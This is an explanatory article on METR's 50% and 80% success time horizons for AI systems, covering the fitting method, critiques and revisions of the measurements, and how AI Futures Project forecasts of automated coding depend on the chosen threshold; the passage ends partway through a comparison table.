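# 50% and 80% success time horizons and what they imply for AI timelines

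## What METR measured at 50% and at 80% success

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing AI research without human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their date assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work down.

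Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate years ahead because they stop at 100%, and AI systems now reach the top of new tests quickly. Scores on different tests also have no common unit, so they cannot be used to compare GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the far stronger models of 2024. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed using human working time as the unit. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which a fitted curve gives the system a stated chance of success, such as 50% or 80%. Time horizons have no upper limit, so forecasters can extend the trend across successive systems into future years.

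METR's headline figure is the time horizon at a 50% chance of success, but METR also publishes a much shorter one at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

### From task results to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, set out the method in March 2025. They assembled 170 tasks from three collections:

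- 97 tasks from HCAST, a set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours;
- 7 tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems of about eight hours each;
- 66 short "software atomic actions" (SWAA), such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, which take between one and 30 seconds.

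One task in the middle of the range takes a person 56 minutes and involves writing a Python script that converts data from one format to another. An eight-hour task involves writing a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies.

METR then timed people on the tasks. These "baseliners" were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and on the HCAST tasks they worked in the same computer environment as the AI systems. METR used more than 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human baseline time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. METR's researchers estimated the time for 21 HCAST tasks that had no such measurement, and they rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours.

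The baseliners had no background knowledge of the project behind each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. Someone who knows the project may need far less time. On a small set of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code.

METR then had each AI system attempt each task about eight times, with tools for running Python and shell commands. An automatic scorer marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the pass mark at human performance, so an attempt that came close to that mark still counted as a failure.

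*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's 2025 finding that leading systems completed nearly all tasks that take people under four minutes, and fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve, a flattened S, to the success rates. It plots them against the logarithm of human baseline time, so every doubling of task length counts as an equal step. METR gives less weight to tasks from a large family of similar tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

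A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average success rate over tasks of that length, so the rate on any one task may be very different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current results, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose 50% horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 80% figure is also an average, so a system may fail some tasks of that length on every attempt.

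### The ratio between the two horizons

METR's success curve has two adjustable numbers for each AI system:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human baseline time of a task, S(t) is the predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which fixes how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, the term in brackets is 1 and S(t) is one half. The 80% horizon comes from setting S(t) to 0.8:

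1 + (t/h)^β = 1/0.8 = 1.25

(t/h)^β = 1/4

t = h × 4^(−1/β)

The 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by 4^(−1/β), so the ratio between them depends only on the slope, β. The 80% horizon is half the 50% horizon when the slope is 2, a quarter when it is 1, and a sixteenth when it is 0.5.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the longest horizons in the original paper, at 59 minutes for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%. The ratio between them is 3.9, which gives a slope of almost exactly 1. GPT-5 was released six months later, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the discussion forum LessWrong, relays METR's figures for it of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Their ratio is 5.5, which gives a slope of about 0.8. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2.3 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but its 80% horizon was only 1.7 times as long because its curve was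 shallower.

Kwa and colleagues report that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons. In the same paper, the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone give a factor of four. People who cite METR sometimes put the typical gap at five times and sometimes at four.

If the slope stayed the same from one AI system to the next, the two horizons would grow at the same rate. From 2019 to 2025 they nearly did. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days), and the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. On that evidence, using the 80% threshold instead of the 50% one doesn't change the speed of the trend, but it delays the date when the trend reaches a given task length. A fourfold gap between the horizons means a delay of two doublings, or about 14 months at that pace, and a fivefold gap means about 16 months.

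### Why METR leads with 50%

The 50% convention comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics used to design exams, which defines a question's difficulty as the level of ability that gives a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Kwa and colleagues adapted the idea by using human time as the measure of difficulty. Using 50% also has a practical advantage, because the fit estimates h directly, whereas the 80% horizon depends on both h and the slope β, so any error in β also affects it. They calculated the 80% series to check whether the choice of 50% had affected the long-run trend, and found that it had not. They interpreted the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons as a sign that systems which sometimes succeed at difficult tasks still cannot do moderately long ones reliably.

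Many users would like a figure at 99%, since few employers would accept failure on one task in five. METR says it has not published one because that would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to time people on reliably. It also says the result would depend heavily on the statistical method and on any faulty tasks in the set.

At 99%, the factor of 4 in the formula becomes 99, so a system with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 1 would have a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. At that level, one faulty task in a hundred would account for all the allowed failures. METR expects the true horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That may well be right, but it extrapolates from two thresholds to a third that METR has not measured.

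### The figures since 2025

METR has changed both its tasks and its calculation since the first paper, so figures from different dates are not always comparable. In January 2026, it replaced the original task set, TH1.0, with a larger one, TH1.1 (METR, 2026). TH1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the others.

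The new tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and lowered the estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. This made the trend steeper. The doubling time of the 50% horizon fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

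In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The software had applied regularization, a penalty that pulls fitted numbers towards zero, to the slope, which made every curve a little too shallow. METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

These changes moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. The original paper reported a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With the corrected fit on the same tasks, Li and colleagues report about 55 and 20 minutes. On TH1.1, before the correction, the figures were 60 and 10 minutes. The highest of the three 80% figures is twice the lowest, and the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon ranges from under three to six.

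The table gives METR's TH1.1 estimates for selected models. The first five rows predate the correction, so their gaps are probably somewhat too wide.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 37 sec | 5.7× | before correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 10 min | 6× | before correction |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 5× | before correction |
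| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 6.7× | before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6× | before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3× | corrected |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9× | corrected |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3× | corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2× | corrected |

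The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widened from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, whose ratio of about ten implies a slope of only 0.6, but it has not kept widening. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had half the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 but a longer 80% horizon, and its gap was no larger than the one in the 2025 paper. The ranking of these models therefore depends on which threshold is used.

How closely growth in the 80% horizon has matched growth in the 50% horizon depends on the end date of the comparison. In the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon only sevenfold. Two months later, with Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon reached almost 19 times its starting value and the 50% horizon at least 16 times. Over those 14 months, the 80% horizon doubled about every 3.3 months and the 50% horizon every 3.5 months or faster. The correction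 would raise the starting 80% figure and so reduce the growth measured from it, but the two series still look roughly parallel, and METR describes the trends as very similar.

The horizons are much less certain than their trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the task set has few very long tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for errors in the human baseline times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the baseline times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

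When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1. The set contains no task longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the far end of the curve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times. It also adds open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which the models did worse.

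*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the doubling times METR found on TH1.1: 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The paired figures in the table all predate the November update, so they cannot show whether the 80% horizon has grown as fast on the longer tasks.

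## How far the 80% figure can be trusted

METR's 50% and 80% horizons come from a single fitted curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements. In his January 2026 METR note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, explained that better results on very long tasks can lower an AI system's 80% horizon. This can happen because two numbers cannot fit the top and the bottom of the curve separately.

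Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1. Its 80% horizon is then 15 minutes, and its 20% horizon is four hours, because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Its successor is no better on short tasks but much better on long ones, and its best-fitting curve has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.7. The successor's 20% horizon rises to almost 11 hours, but its 80% horizon falls to about 12 minutes.

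A few failures on easy tasks can also distort both horizons. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. An occasional failure on a trivial task therefore makes the whole curve shallower, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one.

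Kwa recommends a more flexible curve to anyone who has enough tasks to fit one. METR did not use one because it had too few tasks, wanted a method that people could easily understand, and had to repeat the fit about 300,000 times to calculate its margins of error. Kwa admitted that the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

He estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length to measure a 99% horizon, which is more than TH1.1 has in total. The share of broken tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect system would have an estimated 99% horizon of zero.

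### Two meanings of 80% success

An AI system with an 80% success rate at some task length may solve 80% of the tasks on every attempt and the rest never, or it may solve every task on 80% of its attempts. METR's curve is the same in both cases because it shows only the average success rate. The difference matters to users because a second attempt helps only if the system sometimes solves the task.

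Real systems fall between these extremes, as GPT-5 did on tasks near its 50% horizon in METR's tests. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined repeated attempts by 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. For 83% of the pairings of a system with a task, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and succeeded at the rate the curve predicts for the task's length. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a system can do, rather than about luck on a given attempt.

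A stricter test is whether a system succeeds four times out of four. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a preprint in which Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which a system has a 50% chance of passing this test. On average, this horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1.

If systems always or never solved each task, the 50% horizon for a single success would equal the 50% horizon for four successes in a row. If all tasks of the same length had the same success rate, a 50% chance of four successes in a row would require a success rate of 84% on each attempt. A curve with a slope of 1 reaches 84% at a task length 5.3 times shorter than the single-success horizon. The measured ratios between the two horizons are about midway between 1 and 5.3 on a logarithmic scale.

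### Hazard rates and the 99% horizon

Estimates of very high reliability depend on an assumption about how the chance of failure grows with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple one. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of human working time, given that none has happened yet, and Ord assumed that it stays constant throughout a task. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon, h, as its half-life:

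S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If a system's chance of failing at each moment of a task (its hazard rate) is constant, and it completes half of the tasks of a given length, it will complete a quarter of those twice as long. One possible reason for a constant hazard rate is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them means failing the whole. Ord judged that the resulting exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer parameter, although he had not run a formal comparison. A constant hazard rate also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had the same doubling time, since halving the rate doubles every horizon.

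The table gives horizons as fractions of the 50% horizon. The last column shows the 99% horizon for a system whose 50% horizon is 12 hours, as METR estimates for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/3.1 | 1/6.6 | 1/69 | 10 min |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/99 | 7 min |
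| Logistic, slope 0.7 | about 1/7 | about 1/23 | about 1/700 | 1 min |

Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after it. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by a little over two years under a constant hazard, or by almost three and a half years under a logistic curve with a slope of 0.7.

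People did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, it would have fallen below 1% at 12 hours. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he noted that combining results from people of different abilities could produce the same pattern of success rates.

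Hamilton (2026) then tested whether the hazard rate changes during a task. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which researchers commonly use to study lifetimes and failures. It adds a shape parameter, κ, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI system, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading systems, and about 0.37 for people.

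These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concluded that AI systems probably do not have a constant hazard rate. They do better than his first model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. If κ is 0.6, which Ord says is typical, the 80% horizon is 1/6.6 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of it.

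The data do not show whether the Weibull curve is better than METR's logistic one. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven of the 14 AI systems he compared. The two curves give almost the same horizons at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information is, but very different horizons at 99%.

### What a success curve cannot show about hazards

In November 2026, Zhao proved that a success curve alone cannot show that hazards fall within a task, because tasks of the same length may have different hazards. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half the tasks of each length have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. The success rate on one-hour tasks is then 71%, which suggests a half-life of two hours. Between 8-hour and 16-hour tasks, the success rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, which suggests a half-life of eight hours. The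 hazard appears to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

Zhao showed that constant hazards that differ between tasks can produce any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less, but rising hazards can produce the same curve. The slope is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. That is true of eight of the nine models in the table of METR's estimates above. For the ninth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 80% horizon is slightly more than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

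Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same hazard. The curve for succeeding on both attempts is therefore the ordinary success curve shifted one doubling of task length toward shorter tasks. The shift is larger if the hazard falls during a task and smaller if it rises.

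Zhao applied this test to about 41,600 attempts from TH1.0 and 24,000 from TH1.1. No AI system had a shift clearly above one doubling, so Zhao found no evidence of falling hazards. The five strongest systems in TH1.0 all had shifts clearly below one doubling, even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches to avoid shared technical faults. Zhao could make the same comparison for five systems in TH1.1, and only three had shifts clearly below one. When Zhao compared all pairs of attempts but used only TH1.1 tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest systems had a shift clearly below one.

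Zhao's proof is much firmer than this test, which assumes that attempts are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, and that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. If difficulty for AI systems grows faster than the time humans need, the shift could be less than one doubling even if the hazard doesn't rise during a task. Zhao proposes testing the same tasks at several lengths. Pranay Mahendrakar, whose 2026 preprint Zhao discusses, recommends publishing each task's success rate over repeated attempts.

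### Could the 80% horizon be ten times too long?

The most serious challenge to METR's 80% figures concerns differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed TH1.1 with a form of item response theory that gives each task its own difficulty. Moss then calculated two 80% horizons. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for its length, and the "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a random task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it.

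For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's original estimate of 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the marginal horizon was about 6 minutes. Moss considers the marginal horizon more useful in practice and concludes that METR overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten.

On Moss's exponential trend, the typical 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 and the marginal one in October 2030. With faster-than-exponential growth, the two dates are 11 to 14 months apart.

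METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects both hard and easy tasks at each length, so the horizon it gives is close to the marginal one. Moss accepted that it had been wrong to call METR's figure typical, but doubted that it was marginal either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model using the marginal definition, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

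The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times METR had only estimated. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes tasks seem more varied and shortens the marginal horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian also allowed difficulty to vary between tasks of the same length and averaged over that variation. The success curves they obtained for the strongest AI systems nearly matched an ordinary logistic curve. A tenfold error in the 80% horizon should have produced a visible gap between the curves, so Moss's estimate of the error is probably much too large.

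### Other curves and errors in human times

Barry found signs that METR's 80% horizons are too short. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Errors in human baseline times probably have a similar effect. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length, and that researchers' estimates are even less accurate. If METR records a long task as a short one, a system's failures on it count as failures on a short task, which lowers the 80% horizon. Barry added more errors to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without any errors. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

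| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's published fit | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3× |
| Same curve, adjusted for errors | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0× |
| Success limited to 99.5%, adjusted | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0× |
| Same slope for every AI system, adjusted | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2× |
| Weibull curve, adjusted | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 5.5× |

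The 80% horizon changes less than the 50% horizon, and the gap between them shrinks from tenfold to five- or sixfold. Much of this model's unusually wide gap may therefore come from the fitting method and errors in the human times. The adjusted figures are rough, and Zhao showed that Barry's method overcorrects for some types of error.

Barry also tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system predicted them best. Nguyen and Fithian found that this curve was more accurate than METR's, which uses a separate slope for each system, on 11 of 12 measures. If all systems have the same slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and ranks the systems in the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 at 80% may then be mostly noise.

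Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by allowing a more flexible relationship between human completion time and task difficulty. They found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's 80% horizon rose from 10 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 32 minutes for GPT-5, so part of that rise may reflect only a small gain in ability.

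METR left failed human attempts out of its horizon calculations because, as Kwa explained, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis found the doubling time robust, calculated that counting these attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time could still be affected if METR's stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. Kwa also mentions a colleague's warning that a consistent error in METR's estimated times for longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

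### When the choice of curve matters

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon varies by about a factor of two across the curves that Barry considered reasonable. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, that difference would shift the date at which it reaches a given length by about four months.

The choice of curve matters much more at 99%. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than the logistic curve does, which would move the date by about a year and a half. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks. Mahendrakar likewise concludes that which explanation of failure is right hardly affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability.

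## How forecasters chose a threshold and what it changed

METR used the 50% horizon for its first extrapolation. It extended the seven-month doubling trend to the date when an AI system would have an even chance of completing a one-month task, which METR counts as 167 working hours. In his note for METR, Kwa gives that date as 2030 and lists both it and the doubling time among the project's most important numbers.

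To forecast when AI research will be automated, forecasters have to decide how long a time horizon the AI needs and how often it must succeed at tasks of that length, because reaching a one-month horizon doesn't by itself mean that AI can automate the research.

### Why the AI 2027 forecast used 80%

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and far surpass human ability within about a year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explained the reasoning behind the scenario's dates. It estimated when a leading AI company would have a *superhuman coder*. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times faster, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

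Their simpler model started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extended the trend to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder needs. It then added time for making the AI cheaper and faster, and subtracted about a month because companies may have better models than they have released.

To choose a success rate, the forecasters first considered how a human workforce would score on METR's scale. METR sets a task's length by the average time of the people who succeeded, and roughly half of those people took longer. If an AI were exactly as good as they are, and its successes counted only when it was at least as quick as that average, it would be too slow on about half of the tasks it could do and would fail others outright. An AI as well-rounded as the human workforce would therefore score somewhat below 50%.

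The baseliners' 50% horizon is only about 90 minutes, because their failures lower the human success rate without increasing the measured task lengths. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, host Daniel Filan gives an extreme example. If one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour, METR's method counts it as a one-hour task. An AI that completes 30% of such tasks then has a 50% horizon of less than an hour, although it does far better than most people.

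The AI systems of early 2025 were much less well-rounded than people. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that a system completing 40% of tasks within a human's time and budget would reach only 45% to 50% if given ten times as long. If a superhuman coder were that uneven, they might have needed a success rate above 90%. They expected it to be better at planning and correcting mistakes, so they settled on 80%, which "seems roughly right" and for which METR had already published horizons. They put no uncertainty on this figure, partly because a forecaster can model any change in reliability as a change in the required horizon.

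Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of six months on real work, timed against the best engineers. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, with an 80% confidence interval from one month to 1,200 years. He argued that real projects give poorer feedback than METR's tasks, and that METR's baseliners were not the best engineers and did not know the code. Jurkovic's estimate was much lower, at 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to two working years.

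Jurkovic also thought it possible that AI would outperform people at many coding tasks once its time horizon matched the baseliners' 90 minutes. AI time horizons have since passed 90 minutes at both 50% and 80% success, but in August 2026 the AI Futures Project still expected full coding automation to be some way off.

### What the threshold does to the date

Suppose an AI needs a horizon of 160 hours, which is one working month in Lifland and Jurkovic's units. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes has to double 9.3 times to reach it, and its 50% horizon of 59 minutes 7.35 times. At their central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 42 months from the 80% horizon and 33 months from the 50% horizon, so the choice of threshold moves the date by about nine months.

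The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times. The last column shows the difference if the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio METR found for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 160 hours | 80% horizon reaches 160 hours | Difference | Difference with an eightfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | after 26 months | after 34 months | 7 months | 11 months |
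| 4.5 months | after 33 months | after 42 months | 9 months | 13.5 months |
| 7 months | after 51 months | after 65 months | 14 months | 21 months |

These differences arise only if the forecaster requires the same task length at both success rates. On a curve with a slope of 1, an AI with an 80% horizon of one month has a 50% horizon of four months. A forecaster who requires one-month tasks at 80% success therefore gets the same date as one who requires four-month tasks at 50%.

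Lifland and Jurkovic made this kind of conversion in their second model, which starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench. They guessed that such an AI would complete 60% of eight-hour tasks and that its 80% horizon would be about 3.5 times shorter than eight hours, or roughly 2.5 hours. METR's curve gives a similar factor, 3.1, if the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon.

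Comparing a measured 50% horizon with a requirement set at 80% is a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which is 3.7 doublings short of 160 hours. Its 80% horizon is 1 hour 10 minutes, which is 7.1 doublings short. If the requirement is 160 hours at 80% success, starting from the 50% horizon makes the forecast date 15 months too early, at 4.5 months per doubling.

Uncertainty about the required horizon has a much larger effect. Lifland's range of one month to 1,200 years spans about 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at 4.5 months each. His central estimate is more than six doublings above Jurkovic's, a difference of about 28 months. Even so, both forecasters got a median date of 2027 from the simpler model.

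### Faster-than-exponential growth

Much of the reason is that growth speeds up in their model. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is

T(n) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings the AI needs. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon reaches 160 hours after 24 months and the 80% horizon after 28, so choosing 80% over 50% delays the date by four months instead of nine. The gap between the ends of Lifland's range shrinks from five years to 13 months.

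In mid-2025 a computational physicist who had examined the model's code published a critique arguing that this curve largely determines the answer. It reaches infinity after 45 months even if the starting horizon is a nanosecond. The original model also treated the 10% figure as certain. The critic fitted two other accelerating curves to METR's data, and they matched it about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of only a few months.

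When the critic also ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic had estimated a speedup of only 3% to 30%.

Lifland and AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, acknowledged several mistakes and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. In his appendix to the forecast, Lifland argues that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also give superexponential growth a lower probability. This is a fair reply to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't support the 10% figure, which Lifland told AXRP he chose because it seemed roughly reasonable.

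Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the upper end of his 80% interval moved from 2039 to 2052. Better modelling of diminishing returns to software research added 13 months, and making superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons added another 5 months. None of the changes concerned the 80% threshold.

His main argument for superexponential growth is that AI will eventually do better than the best human at practically every task. Its success rate would then stay high at every task length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth can never reach. He also thinks that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks. Filan replied that METR's definition complicates the argument, because it bases a task's length on the people who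 succeeded and ignores how many failed.

Lifland expects the success curve to flatten as AI gets better at long tasks, although he has seen no clear sign of this yet. If he is right, the 50% horizon will become infinite before the 80% horizon does. The gap will grow without limit, so no fixed conversion between them will work.

The assumption about how time horizons grow matters more than the choice between 50% and 80%. Kwa points out that changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's later model, how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2050.

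### The AI Futures Project's later forecasts

The later model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), forecasts an *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. This is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder because the AI doesn't have to match a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast. The model still uses the 80% horizon that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen in April.

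With median parameters and superexponential growth, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. The project attributes the five-year delay to four changes:

- about two years to a smaller speedup from AI-assisted research before the milestone;
- about one year to slower expected growth in computing power and staff;
- about one year to counting the computing power that experiments need;
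- about one year to new parameter estimates.

Of the change in the forecast date that came from new parameter estimates, 0.6 years was due to 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. The project acknowledged that looking only at 80% horizons ignored Claude Opus 4.5's good result at 50%. The choice of threshold therefore affected the new date, but only slightly compared with the other changes.

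Measured 80% horizons later caught up with the April 2025 forecast. The table compares METR's TH1.1 estimates with the forecast's two main growth curves. Both curves start from 15 minutes in February 2025 and exclude any speedup from AI-assisted research.

| Model | Measured 80% horizon | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 42 min | 1 h | 1 h 5 min |
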